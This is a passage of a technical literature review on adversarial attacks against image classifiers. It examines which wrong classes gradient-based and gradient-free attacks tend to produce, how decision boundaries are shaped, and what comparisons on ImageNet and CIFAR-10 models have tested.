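Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, argue that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted. When they ran 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, more than 40% of dog images were classified as cats, and a similar share of cat images were classified as dogs. An even spread across the nine wrong classes would put 11% in each. They call similar classes like these "hard class pairs" and trace the effect to the cross-entropy gradient.

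Let $h$ be the features just before the last layer, $w_k$ the weight vector of rival class $k$, and $p_k$ its probability. For a network that classifies clean images perfectly, they give the gradient as

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = \Big(\sum_{k \neq s} p_k w_k\Big)\nabla_x h$$

As in the full cross-entropy gradient, each rival class's influence is weighted by its probability. That probability depends on $w_k \cdot h$, which equals the product of the lengths of $w_k$ and $h$ and the cosine of the angle between them. Hou and colleagues found that the weight vectors have nearly equal lengths, so the angle largely determines which rival has the most influence.

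Small differences in angle have large effects on the class probabilities because the softmax is exponential. Suppose the length of a dog image's feature vector times the length of each class's weight vector is 20, and the features have a cosine of 0.4 with "cat" and 0.1 with "truck". The logits are then 8 and 2, and cat gets about 400 times the probability of truck.

Their omission of the source class from the formula is harder to justify. In the full gradient, the push away from the source has the same total weight as the combined pull of all the rivals. Both shrink at the same rate as the network becomes more certain, so the push can't be ignored if the pull is kept. The formula may exaggerate how directly the attack heads for the hard partner, although the rivals' weights relative to one another are still correct.

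Although the derivation concerns gradients, Square Attack and EvoBA also favour the highest-scoring wrong classes. A class that contributes most to the gradient on the clean image usually starts ahead of the other wrong classes in these searches too.

Hou and colleagues also trained a network with more emphasis on hard pairs, and the share of dog images that PGD turned into cats fell to 30.6%. This is a more direct test than comparing different attacks, because only the training differed. But the share is of all dog images, so if the new network also resisted more attacks, cats could still make up as large a share of the remaining mistakes as before.

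### The effect of adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images with their correct labels. It makes the network harder to fool and also seems to draw related classes closer together.

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* by reducing networks to their linear parts. They removed the activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. The resulting network is a linear function of the image, with one weight vector for each class. They then computed the cosine between every pair of these vectors.

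In adversarially trained networks, the cosines were close to 1 for two animals or two vehicles and close to −1 for an animal and a vehicle. Networks with standard training showed no such clear grouping. Bai and colleagues found the pattern on CIFAR-10, on STL-10 (another set of ten everyday classes), and on two sets they assembled. One had 20 classes from CIFAR-100, and the other, which they call ImageNet-10, had ten classes from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

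A stripped-down network is a rough substitute for the original because it no longer classifies images in the same way. Bai and colleagues therefore also measured the average features of each class in the complete networks. After adversarial training, classes in the same group were again closer together.

CIFAR-10 is the only dataset on which they linked the clustering to attack results. They ran PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, and recorded how often images of each class ended in each other class. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, attacks often changed the predicted class from one animal to another, but the success rate from vehicles to animals fell almost to zero. Six of the nine wrong classes for a vehicle are animals, so if attacks on vehicles ended in each wrong class equally often, two thirds would end in an animal class.

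A likely reason is that adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to the faint patterns that might change a label from truck to frog. To change the label within the same perturbation budget, the attack has to alter visible features that the two classes share, and related classes share more of them.

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 networks trained to resist attacks and found that untargeted attacks led to only a limited number of classes. This is consistent with attacks ending in similar classes but doesn't prove it, because images from many unrelated classes could also end in the same few.

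These results make it risky to apply findings from robust networks to ordinary ones. Jeanneret and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, and that training may partly explain why its mistakes fell in such similar classes. Ozbulak's figures suggest that ordinary ImageNet networks also favour similar classes, but don't show whether the effect is equally strong.

### Targets chosen by meaning

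A targeted attack tries to make a model predict a particular wrong class. If similar classes attract attacks, they should also be easier to reach as targets. Filus and Cruz-Duarte tested this on three ImageNet networks in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, choosing as the target the wrong class most or least similar in meaning to the true one. They measured similarity with WordNet, two language models (BERT and TinyLLAMA) and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

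The table gives the percentage of images that reached a target class chosen using WordNet. In each cell, the first figure is for the most similar class and the second for the least similar. MIM is an iterative gradient attack that carries momentum from one step to the next.

| Attack | EfficientNetV2-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 30 / 4 | 46 / 24 | 24 / 11 |
| FGSM | 27 / 2 | 18 / 4 | 13 / 2 |
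| SPSA | 22 / 2 | 38 / 9 | 23 / 4 |
| MIM | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 95 / 95 |
| PGD | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |

C&W, FGSM and the query-based SPSA all reached similar classes far more easily than dissimilar ones. This is the closest these studies come to showing the same pattern in both kinds of attack, although SPSA isn't strictly gradient-free because it estimates gradients.

Similarity made no difference for MIM and PGD, because they reached almost every target. The effect therefore depends on the attack's strength. C&W's low success rates are probably due to the settings, since Carlini and Wagner had reached even the least likely class on ImageNet with small changes to the images.

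When Filus and Cruz-Duarte aimed FGSM at the least similar class, the attack changed the label of 88% to 94% of images but produced the target label for at most 4%. Nearly all the images whose label changed ended in a class that was neither the source nor the target, much like the transfers that Ozbulak and colleagues studied.

Similarity in meaning also only partly matched similarity in the networks' weights. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ranked the other classes by how similar their final-layer weights were to those of the true class, on a scale where the closest is near 0 and the furthest is 1. For each attack on each network, they averaged the ranks of the resulting labels. With the least similar targets, the highest average was 0.49 for WordNet and 0.57 for CLIP. A randomly chosen class would average about 0.5, so the targets least similar in meaning were hardly further from the true class,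 measured by weights, than random ones. With the most similar targets, the highest average was 0.23 for both WordNet and CLIP.

A weaker form of the pattern appears in current multimodal models, which take both images and text. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes attacks meant to make 12 such models mistake one picture for another. For all 12, the source and target pictures were more alike on average in successful attacks than in failed ones. The differences were small, and the researchers don't treat them as causal because they sorted the pictures by outcome afterwards.

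The arrangement of classes can't fully determine where an attack ends. When Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA and PGD, the neighbouring classes were the same for both, yet FDA ended in far lower-ranked classes. This suggests that an attack tends to end in a similar class only if it leaves the features that class shares with the source largely intact.

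## What the resulting class reveals about decision boundaries

An attack might change an image's label from "tabby" to "laptop" because the laptop class has the nearest decision boundary to the image. Alternatively, the laptop score might rise faster than any other as the image changes, or the laptop region might fill more of the space within the attack's reach. These are separate properties of the network, and researchers who disagree about which classes attacks end in often take the label as evidence of different properties.

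### Nearest boundary, steepest rise and largest region

The class with the nearest boundary is the one that the smallest change to the input would reach. For flat boundaries, this is the class with the smallest $|m_k| / \|\nabla m_k\|$, the distance DeepFool uses.

The class that gains on the source class fastest per unit of change to the input is the one whose margin gradient has the largest norm, no matter how far behind it starts.

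Which wrong class fills the most volume within the perturbation budget depends on where the decision boundaries lie in every direction, so it cannot be determined from a single gradient.

In the tabby example, suppose the margin gradients have the lengths in this table:

| Class | Margin | Length of margin gradient | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | −0.8 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Egyptian cat | −2.5 | 3 | 0.83 |
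| Laptop | −8.0 | 5 | 1.60 |

Tiger cat has the nearest boundary and laptop has the steepest rise. As in the earlier two-number example, C&W can end in either, depending on its confidence setting $\kappa$. The smallest change that puts class $k$ ahead of the source by $\kappa$ has a length of

$$\frac{|m_k| + \kappa}{\|\nabla m_k\|}$$

As $\kappa$ grows, the starting margin matters less and the gradient matters more. With the numbers in the table, the shortest change ends in tiger cat for $\kappa$ below 2.6, in Egyptian cat between 2.6 and 5.75, and in laptop above 5.75.

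DeepFool and C&W at $\kappa = 0$ search for the nearest decision boundary but may not find it. The Boundary Attack can also reach it if it runs for long enough. Square Attack favours the rival class with the smallest margin, which often, but not always, has the nearest boundary.

FGSM with a large step comes closest to finding the class whose margin rises fastest, but only along the one direction it takes. If that direction is $v$ and the step has length $t$, the margin of class $k$ becomes roughly $m_k + t\,(\nabla m_k \cdot v)$. As $t$ grows, the resulting label depends less on the starting margins $m_k$ and more on the slopes $\nabla m_k \cdot v$.

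PGD is a mixture, since its first steps favour rivals with small margins and its later steps strengthen whichever class is in the lead.

None of these attacks finds the largest region by sampling. An attacker could do so by labelling many random points within the budget, but nearly all of them would keep the source label. A region can be very easy to reach and still have almost no volume. Suppose a flat boundary with a rival class lies only a tenth of the way from the image to the edge of an L2 budget. An attack that heads straight for the boundary will cross it easily. For a random point in the same budget, the distance moved towards the boundary has a standard deviation of about 1/388 of the budget, for the same geometric reason that random noise is so inefficient. The boundary is then about 39 standard deviations away, and the region beyond it holds less than one part in $10^{300}$ of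 the volume.

### How close the unrelated classes are

The distances that Carlini and Wagner measured on Inception v3 show that an attack can reach an unrelated label without changing the image much. Besides the L2 attack, they built one attack that minimises the largest change to any pixel value and another that minimises how many pixels change. All three reached every target they tried on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table lists the average changes for the two additional attacks alongside the L2 distances from earlier, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

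| Target class | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.32 | 0.004 | 48 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.006 | 410 |
| Hardest | 2.22 | 0.01 | 5,200 |

The easiest and hardest targets seem to come from a sample of only 100 classes, so the true nearest class is probably closer than 0.32 and the true furthest class is probably further than 2.22.

The average case doesn't have this problem and is the most useful here. Its target is a random wrong class, and about 95% of class pairs count as unrelated by the thresholds of Mopuri and colleagues. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 numbers. An L2 change of 0.96 spread evenly over them changes each by less than half of one brightness level out of 255, and even the hardest targets needed only about 1.1 levels.

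A typical PGD attack has a budget of 8 levels. The hardest targets needed a maximum change of about 2.6 levels, so their regions lie well inside that budget. If PGD turns a tabby into a laptop, the laptop region may have been very close to the original image, and the label alone doesn't show how far the image had to move.

Carlini and Wagner claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any desired label. Their own averages don't fit this claim well, since flipping that bit changes a value by only one level, and reaching a target label took a change of about 1.5 levels on average.

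How much closer the nearest class is than the others depends on the norm. Compared with the easiest target class, a random one required 3 times as much change in the L2 norm, 8.5 times as many changed pixels, and only 1.5 times as much change in the L-infinity norm. An L-infinity attack that slightly overshoots the nearest boundary can therefore reach more other classes than an L2 attack that overshoots by the same proportion.

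The gap between the easiest and hardest target classes is also wider on ImageNet than on smaller datasets. In the L2 norm, the hardest target took 6.9 times as much change as the easiest on ImageNet, 3 times as much on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 times on MNIST. With ten classes, even the furthest one is fairly close, so the class an attack ends in is weaker evidence about distance on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

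### Classes that absorb many images

Some attacks send very different images to the same few classes. If attacks found only the boundary nearest each image, the resulting classes should be about as varied as the images.

Universal perturbations, which add one fixed pattern to every image, caused GoogLeNet to assign the validation images to only 17% of the 1,000 classes, even though the validation set contains pictures of all of them.

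The concentration can be much stronger. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attacked ImageNet networks with a convolutional filter, a small grid of weights. For each pixel, the filter computes a weighted sum of the surrounding pixel values, and the attack adds the result to the pixel. They chose the weights to maximise the model's error over a set of training images, with a penalty that kept the weights small. This step needs access to the model, but the attack can then apply the same filter to any image in a single pass, without gradients or queries.

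They recorded the resulting classes for 5 by 5 filters on ResNet-50, using images from ImageNet V2, a newer ImageNet test set with the same classes as the original. They trained one filter at each of two strengths. The weaker filter changed the image by about 8 brightness levels (root mean square), and the stronger one by about 26.

With the weaker filter, 39.1% of successful attacks ended in "window screen", and no other class accounted for more than 1.6%. With the stronger filter, the leading classes were "swing" (20.1%), "mountain bike" (10.4%) and "dung beetle" (3.0%). An even spread would put 0.1% in each class. No class was in the top five at both filter strengths.

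The published text gives only "X" and "Y" for the total number of classes reached, so it's unclear whether the filter reached more or fewer classes than the universal perturbations did.

The most natural explanation is that many images share a direction that raises the same class's logit. A window screen is a fine mesh, and the weaker filter's top five classes also included spider web, harp and shopping basket, which all have thin repeated lines. A 3 by 3 filter that Warnecke and Rieck trained on the same network has neighbouring weights of opposite sign, which exaggerates fine detail. If the 5 by 5 filter did something similar, it would add a mesh-like texture to every picture. That texture would raise the "window screen" logit on a photograph of a dog as well as on one of a car.

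On this explanation, images get the window-screen label because the score for that class rises steeply along one kind of change. This doesn't show that the window-screen region is large. The filter came from training and isn't an even sample of the possible changes, and the region's extent in other directions doesn't affect how many images end up in it. A long, narrow region lying along the filter's direction could take in as many images as a vast one.

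"Window screen" dropped to less than 2.5% of cases at the higher strength. A class with a very large region might be expected to stay near the top, so the drop is some evidence that the size of its region doesn't explain why "window screen" led. But the two filters differ in direction as well as strength, and either difference could have caused the drop.

A better test would apply the same filter at different strengths. Warnecke and Rieck come close with a simpler attack that requires no training. They used a Sobel filter, a standard method for finding edges, and subtracted more and more of the edges from a picture. VGG-13's label changed several times as they did so. This is only one illustration, but in it the label depends on the distance from the original picture even though the kind of change stays the same.

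### Moving from one class to another and back

Turning one class into another is usually about as easy as the reverse, with some clear exceptions. If the resulting class measured how close two classes are, the two directions should always be about equally easy, for example dogs into cats and cats into dogs.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies an evolutionary attack that may change only one pixel, but by any amount. Each candidate solution is a pixel's position and its new colour. In every generation, the attack combines existing candidates to make 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent only if it does better.

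The class-pair maps show the number of successful attacks from each class to each other class on three networks. They cover only CIFAR-10, using both the original test images and a set from Kaggle that also includes rotated, blurred and noisy copies.

Most of the maps were nearly symmetric. Dogs and cats were an especially vulnerable pair, as Hou and colleagues also found with PGD on CIFAR-10. So at least one pair of similar classes is especially vulnerable to both a gradient-based and a gradient-free attack, although the two studies used different networks and budgets.

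Ships and airplanes were an exception. On the original images, the attack very often turned ships into airplanes, but not the reverse. On the Kaggle images, ships were easy to turn into other classes for one network, while other classes were hard to turn into ships.

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) points out that the boundary is the same set of points in both directions. This difference therefore can't come from the boundary changing with the direction of travel.

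Images of one class can lie closer to a shared boundary than images of the other, so an attack may cross it more easily in one direction. Su and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may come from the boundary's shape together with how close natural images are to it. Suppose that photographs of ships typically lie 1 unit from the boundary with airplanes, and photographs of airplanes lie 3 units from it. An attack that can move an image 2 units will turn ships into airplanes but not airplanes into ships.

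An untargeted attack can turn ships into airplanes more often than airplanes into ships, even when both classes are equally far from their shared boundary. For example, both might lie 1 unit from that boundary. If it is the nearest boundary for ships, but airplanes lie only half a unit from the boundary with birds, a minimum-distance attack will turn most ships into airplanes and most airplanes into birds.

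A count of how often attacks make a network classify tabbies as tiger cats therefore describes where photographs of tabbies lie relative to the tiger-cat boundary. It is a poor measure of how similar the two classes are in general. The count also depends on the network, since the exceptions to symmetry on the Kaggle images differed between networks.

The class an attack ends in is also only one of the classes near an image. On the Kaggle images, Su and colleagues could move the average image into about two wrong classes (1.7 to 2.3, depending on the network) by changing a single pixel, and they could move one picture of a dog into all nine. These figures cover only a tiny part of an image's surroundings, because changing one pixel alters 3 of the image's 3,072 numbers.

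Su and colleagues also attacked 150 ImageNet images on AlexNet and changed the label of 16% of them, but they didn't map the class pairs. A full map would be hard to fill in with untargeted attacks, because ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes. One attack on each of the 50,000 validation images would leave at least 95% of the pairs empty. Targeted attacks would fill in more of the map, but they show only which classes an attack can reach.

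### Curved boundaries

The distances in the tabby example assume flat boundaries, but a real boundary can curve towards the image or away from it. If two rival classes are almost equally close, slight curvature can change which one is nearest.

Consider an image with two numbers, both starting at 0, and two rivals with these margins:

$$m_A = x_1 - 1 \qquad m_B = x_1^2 + x_2 - 1.1$$

Class A's boundary is a straight line at a distance of 1 from the starting point. Class B's margin has a gradient of (0, 1) there, so a linear approximation puts B's boundary at a distance of 1.1 and makes A the nearest class.

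But B's boundary is a parabola that curves around the image. Its nearest point, at about (0.77, 0.5), is only 0.92 from the start, so B is nearer than A. DeepFool would still end in A. It would follow the flat estimate to (1, 0), add its 2% overshoot, and stop at (1.02, 0), where A's margin is positive and B's is slightly negative.

C&W can go wrong in a similar way, even though it doesn't assume that boundaries are flat. Following the gradient can lead it to a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. To reduce this risk, Carlini and Wagner propose restarting the attack from several random points near the original image.

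They also give a reason to think flat estimates are often good. On 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the target class's logit rose almost linearly along the straight path from the original image to the altered one, with a correlation above 0.9. However, this tests only the class the attack reached. If two other classes lie at distances of 1 and 1.1, the estimate could put them in the wrong order even if each logit is very nearly linear.

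Earlier measurements also suggest that the boundary near natural images is flat in almost all directions, according to summaries by Su and colleagues and by Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (2026). But attacks search for the few curved directions, in which Su and colleagues say images are most sensitive to change.

Paiton and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. They measured the curvature of the boundary at points near an image and found that it was markedly greater in the directions in which the boundary was closest than in random directions. At every point they examined, the boundary curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others, like a saddle. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

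Estimates that treat the boundary as flat are therefore least reliable in the directions where DeepFool uses them. None of these studies measures how often the estimate picks the wrong class. Errors in the estimate should matter least when the runner-up class is much closer than any other, and most when several classes are at similar distances.

### Measuring the boundary without relying on labels

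The two geometry papers from 2026 measure the decision boundary more directly than a list of resulting classes can. One estimates the boundary's total size, and the other explores its shape around individual images.

Burfitt and colleagues estimate the boundary's surface volume, which is the equivalent of surface area in many dimensions. They can't measure this directly, so they estimate the volume of a thin layer around the boundary. For a layer that extends a small distance $\varepsilon$ to either side, a formula that the mathematician Hermann Weyl published in 1939 gives

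$$\text{volume of layer} \approx 2\varepsilon \times \text{surface volume}$$

The layer's volume is estimated by running FGSM on 100,000 random points from a chosen part of image space. If a change no larger than $\varepsilon$ alters a point's label, the point lies in the layer. The share of such points is a lower bound on the volume, because FGSM can miss a nearby boundary.

They tested small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes) and CIFAR-10. In the convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images tended to be smallest at or just before the training setting that gave the best accuracy on new images.

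This measures the surface between regions, not their volume. A small region with a crumpled edge could have more boundary than a large region with a smooth one. The estimate also combines the boundaries between all pairs of classes, so it can't show which class a given image is most likely to end in.

Burfitt and colleagues mention work by Cao and Gong that comes closer to measuring the largest region. To distinguish ordinary images from adversarial ones, Cao and Gong drew random points around each image and measured what share of the neighbourhood each class filled. This measure would be informative around an adversarial image near a boundary, but the geometry of random noise suggests that around an ordinary image the source class would fill almost all of the neighbourhood unless the neighbourhood were very large.

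Burfitt and colleagues present their experiments as a proof of concept. The sampling error doesn't depend directly on the number of dimensions, so the counting could extend to ImageNet. Finding the boundary would be harder. They report that FGSM works badly at points far from the training data, where the gradient can be zero in practice. Separating the result by class pair would also require far more samples, because CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes and ImageNet has 499,500, about five times the number of points they sampled.

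Paiton and colleagues studied ResNet-50 and a larger network, WideResNet-70-16, on CIFAR-10, with further tests on MNIST. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they looked for the shortest change that altered the label. They then looked for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, and continued until they had 50 mutually perpendicular directions.

The boundary was close in many directions. On the ResNet-50 with standard training, an L2 change of 0.25 reduced accuracy to 2% along the first direction and to about 10% along the tenth. The changes became visible only beyond the 50th direction.

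The label an attack produces may not identify one clearly nearest class. If many directions lead to a boundary at similar distances, an attack can find a change close to the smallest possible and still miss the nearest class. This could happen to the Boundary Attack, which ended slightly farther from the original images than DeepFool did on ImageNet. But several directions can lead to the same class, so finding 50 close boundary points doesn't mean that 50 classes are close.

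Paiton and colleagues recorded which classes the directions led to. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training made the mix of nearby classes more even for eight of the ten source classes, with bird and ship as the exceptions. In the larger network, it did so for six of the ten. They conclude that adversarial training makes the nearby classes less closely related in meaning to the source.

That seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that attacks on adversarially trained networks mostly turn animals into other animals, but the two studies measured different things. Bai and colleagues recorded the one class that each PGD attack ended in, whereas Paiton and colleagues counted every class found along 50 directions, most of which an ordinary attack would never take. Adversarial training could make the nearest class more similar to the source while making the other nearby classes more varied,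 though neither study tested this explanation.

These results may not carry over to ImageNet. They were consistent across two architectures, but training affected them more than architecture did, and a ResNet-50 input image on ImageNet has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. The curvature measurements also need networks with smooth outputs, so Paiton and colleagues trained theirs with a smooth activation function. Many ImageNet networks use a piecewise linear one, which gives boundaries made of flat pieces joined at creases, so the method would have to be adapted.

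The search would also have to cover more directions on ImageNet, where fifty could lead to at most 5% of the 999 wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, fifty are enough to reveal all nine.

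## What direct comparisons on ImageNet models have tested

No one seems to have published the most direct test of the common account, which would be to run untargeted gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on the same ImageNet images and list the classes they end in. The closest comparisons either fix the target class in advance or don't report the resulting classes. Such a list could still exist in a paper about something else, because abstracts rarely mention resulting classes.

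Researchers have had some reason to ignore which classes untargeted attacks end in. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that targeted attacks on ImageNet rarely transfer, so many studies use untargeted transfers to show that an attack works and never look at the resulting classes. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) cites the view that accuracy under targeted attacks is a much more meaningful measure on ImageNet than accuracy under untargeted ones. Brunner and colleagues argue that an untargeted attack isn't truly adversarial when many of the classes are redundant. On that view, changing "tabby" to "tiger cat" barely counts as a success, so there is little reason to record how often it happens.

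### BIM against an evolutionary attack

Chitic and colleagues ran two targeted attacks towards the same randomly chosen classes, using BIM as the gradient-based attack. They tested ten images for each pair of classes on all ten networks, and both attacks changed the images in steps of 2/255.

The evolutionary attack keeps 40 copies of the image and ranks them by the probability the network assigns to the target class. In each generation it leaves the best ten unchanged, replaces the worst twenty with mutated versions of the others, and mixes parts of different copies. BIM takes five steps along the gradient. The two attacks have the same goal, because a higher target probability always means a lower cross-entropy loss for that target.

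BIM always reached the target class, but the network assigned that class a probability of at least 0.999 in only 549 of BIM's 1,000 runs, compared with 716 for the evolutionary attack. Both attacks met this threshold on 437 combinations of image and network, which came from 84 original images. Chitic and colleagues kept the matched pair of altered images from each combination.

BIM altered every pixel, mostly by small amounts, while the evolutionary attack left 9.3% of the pixel values untouched and spread the sizes of its changes more evenly across the allowed range. BIM's changes were mainly low-frequency, so they varied gradually across the picture, whereas the evolutionary attack added white noise, which contains all frequencies equally.

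Chitic and colleagues then filtered out one band of frequencies at a time. Low frequencies mattered most for both attacks, but BIM's images kept the target label under more filters. The evolutionary attack's images usually went back to the source class, so they seem to need almost the whole spectrum.

One would expect white noise from an attack that mutates randomly chosen pixels. By contrast, Square Attack changes whole squares at once, and the biased Boundary Attack can use smooth Perlin patterns. The frequency result therefore describes this evolutionary attack better than it describes gradient-free attacks in general.

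When Chitic and colleagues cut the images into four pieces and rearranged them, 41.8% of BIM's images still received the target label, compared with 4.5% of the evolutionary attack's images. The stopping rule may explain part of this difference. The evolutionary attack stopped when the target's probability reached 0.999, but BIM always took all five steps and could go further. At a probability of 0.999999, the target's lead in logits is about twice as large as at 0.999.

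### Transfer and internal activations

The other nine networks misclassified few of the images. They gave BIM's images the target label in 5.4% of cases and never gave it to the evolutionary attack's images. They gave a label that was neither the source nor the target in 3.2% of cases for BIM and 5.5% for the evolutionary attack.

These last two figures are hard to interpret because the networks had already mislabelled about 3% of the original 100 images, so some of the apparent transfers may be ordinary mistakes. Chitic and colleagues don't list the labels the networks gave, which would have been the closest thing in their study to a final class that wasn't fixed in advance.

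They also made the changes up to three times as strong. In the example they present as typical, this eventually made BIM's image fool other networks but didn't help the evolutionary attack's image. This is some evidence that BIM's advantage in transfer comes partly from the direction of its changes, not only from their size.

Chitic and colleagues measured activations in the second-to-last layer of the networks. A unit in this layer supports a class if its weight for that class is positive and counts against it if the weight is negative. The table gives the average change in activation for four of the ten networks, with the evolutionary attack (EA) first in each cell and BIM second.

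| Network | Units supporting the target | Units against the source | Units supporting the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.17 / 0.21 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| MobileNet | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.18 / 0.26 | −0.09 / −0.05 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.30 / 0.32 | 0.17 / 0.20 | −0.02 / −0.05 |
| VGG-19 | 0.33 / 0.29 | 0.21 / 0.20 | −0.09 / −0.17 |

Both attacks worked mainly by strengthening units that supported the target or counted against the source. BIM had the larger effect on nine of the ten networks for both kinds of unit, but the differences were often small compared with the variation between images. Neither attack had much effect on the units that supported the source, whose average change was between −0.17 and +0.02 on every network.

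That doesn't fit well with the idea that following a gradient mostly erases the source class. But BIM was following the gradient towards a target here, and an untargeted attack follows a different one. The direction that raises the target's log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

On a clean image that the network classifies confidently, $p_s$ is close to 1 and the direction is roughly $\nabla z_t - \nabla z_s$. BIM therefore moves the image toward the chosen target even if the network assigns that class a very low probability. An untargeted attack would give such a class almost no weight at first.

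The study can't show which class each attack would end in without a target, because Chitic and colleagues chose the target classes in advance. Both images in each of the 437 pairs therefore end in the same class, and the networks had given these target classes probabilities of at most about 0.002 on the original images.

### The first wrong label on the way to a target

A targeted attack can still pass through other classes before it reaches its target. Chitic's doctoral thesis, *Evolutionary Algorithm-based Adversarial Attacks Against Image Classification Convolutional Neural Networks*, records when this happened. The attack ran on ten networks with the same 100 images and stopped when the target's probability reached 0.75 or after 10,000 generations.

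The thesis counts a run as an untargeted success once the model stops classifying the image as its source class. This happened in 97% of runs, after an average of 2,183 generations. The target class became the top prediction after an average of 2,712 generations. The attack aimed for the target class throughout, so the untargeted successes are by-products of targeted runs.

On ResNet-101, images left the source class after an average of 2,550 generations and reached the target class after 2,586, so they usually went straight to the target or reached it soon after leaving the source. On VGG-19, the averages were 2,019 and 3,188, which suggests that many images spent a long time in other classes. The thesis shows the labels for only one picture, so it is unclear which classes these usually were.

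The picture shows a llama, and the target was "agama", a kind of lizard. The first wrong label was "Arabian camel" on three of the four networks shown and "frilled lizard" on the fourth. Camels are close relatives of llamas, so the search apparently crossed a nearby boundary even though the target was a lizard. The frilled lizard is closer to the target, and the attack may well have ended there because it was adding lizard-like features. One picture is too little evidence to show which happens more often.

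Chitic also tested an attack that tried to make all ten classes equally likely, on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a dog, the probability of "cat" rose first, after about 20 generations, and "horse" followed after about 80. In general, the first classes to rise were the ones that had ranked highest on the clean image, and they typically belonged to the same broad group, animals or objects. This supports the idea that a gradient-free search reaches similar classes first, but the experiment covered only ten images and did not include a gradient-based attack for comparison.

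The targeted runs on CIFAR-10 give that idea less support. Chitic reports that the attack took fewer generations to turn an animal into another animal than into an object, and fewer to turn an object into another object than into an animal. The averages fit this when the attack measured image similarity by L2 distance, with 36 generations for animal to animal and 42 for animal to object. With a structural measure of similarity, those averages were 41 and 38, and the order also reversed for objects.

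In *One evolutionary algorithm deceives humans and ten convolutional neural networks*, Topal, Chitic and Leprevost compare this attack with other white-box and black-box attacks and include an untargeted scenario. They judge the attacks by success rate and by the visual quality of the images.

### Detecting attacks with CLIP

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran untargeted attacks, including the gradient-based PGD and DeepFool and the gradient-free Square Attack, on four classifiers. However, they studied how to detect the attacks rather than which classes the attacks ended in. Their main tests used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and they also used a five-class set of road-surface photographs.

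Their detector uses CLIP to measure how closely an image matches ten phrases, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It combines the ten similarities into one score, using 200 clean images to set each phrase's weight. The table gives the percentage chance that an attacked image scores higher than a clean one, which would be 50 if the detector were guessing.

| Classifier | PGD | Square Attack | DeepFool |
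|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 99.7 | 93.6 | 77.6 |
| ResNet34 | 98.0 | 95.6 | 85.6 |
| DeiT-Small | 98.2 | 97.8 | 78.6 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95.4 | 98.2 | 63.5 |

Square Attack groups with PGD here, but it grouped with DeepFool in Armenta's measurements of logits. Gradient access did not determine the grouping in either study. Square Attack and PGD probably group together here because both had an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which Square Attack's opening stripes use in full, while DeepFool looks for a small L2 change. Krakover and colleagues also found that DeepFool's changes tended to follow the edges in the picture, which made them look less like noise.

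The scores don't measure how well the resulting label fits the image. The detector never uses that label, so a tabby classified as a laptop could get the same score as one classified as a tiger cat. CLIP could in principle compare the altered image with the names of both classes, but the prompts would need careful wording. The phrase "A noisy image" was almost useless for detecting any of the attacks, while "An image with noise", which means nearly the same thing, worked.

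### Other differences between the attacks

Even if these studies had recorded which classes untargeted attacks ended in, they wouldn't have isolated the effect of gradients, because the attacks also differ in other ways, such as their stopping rules.

Gradient-based and gradient-free attacks often use different loss functions. Standard PGD uses cross-entropy and Square Attack uses a margin loss, so comparing them would not separate the effect of using gradients from the effect of changing the loss. Ganeshan and colleagues found that switching from cross-entropy to a margin loss has an effect even within PGD.

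Using different norms causes a similar problem, because the nearest class in the L2 norm may not be the nearest in the L-infinity norm. Converting one budget into the other doesn't help much, since the two budgets rule out different changes.

Attacks that receive scores usually start from the original image, as Suya and colleagues explain, but label-only attacks usually start from a different image and may still be in that image's class when their queries run out. An untargeted comparison should therefore record the starting label as well as the final one.

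Query limits can change which images count as successes. A search with only a few hundred queries may succeed only on images that were already near a boundary, which would make its resulting classes look unusually close. Giving attacks equal numbers of steps wouldn't be fair either. In Chitic and colleagues' comparison, the evolutionary attack could evaluate up to about 4 million images in a run (40 copies over 103,000 generations), while BIM computed five gradients. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing transfer attacks by running time instead of iterations. For studying resulting classes, plotting the results against the number of queries would be more informative.

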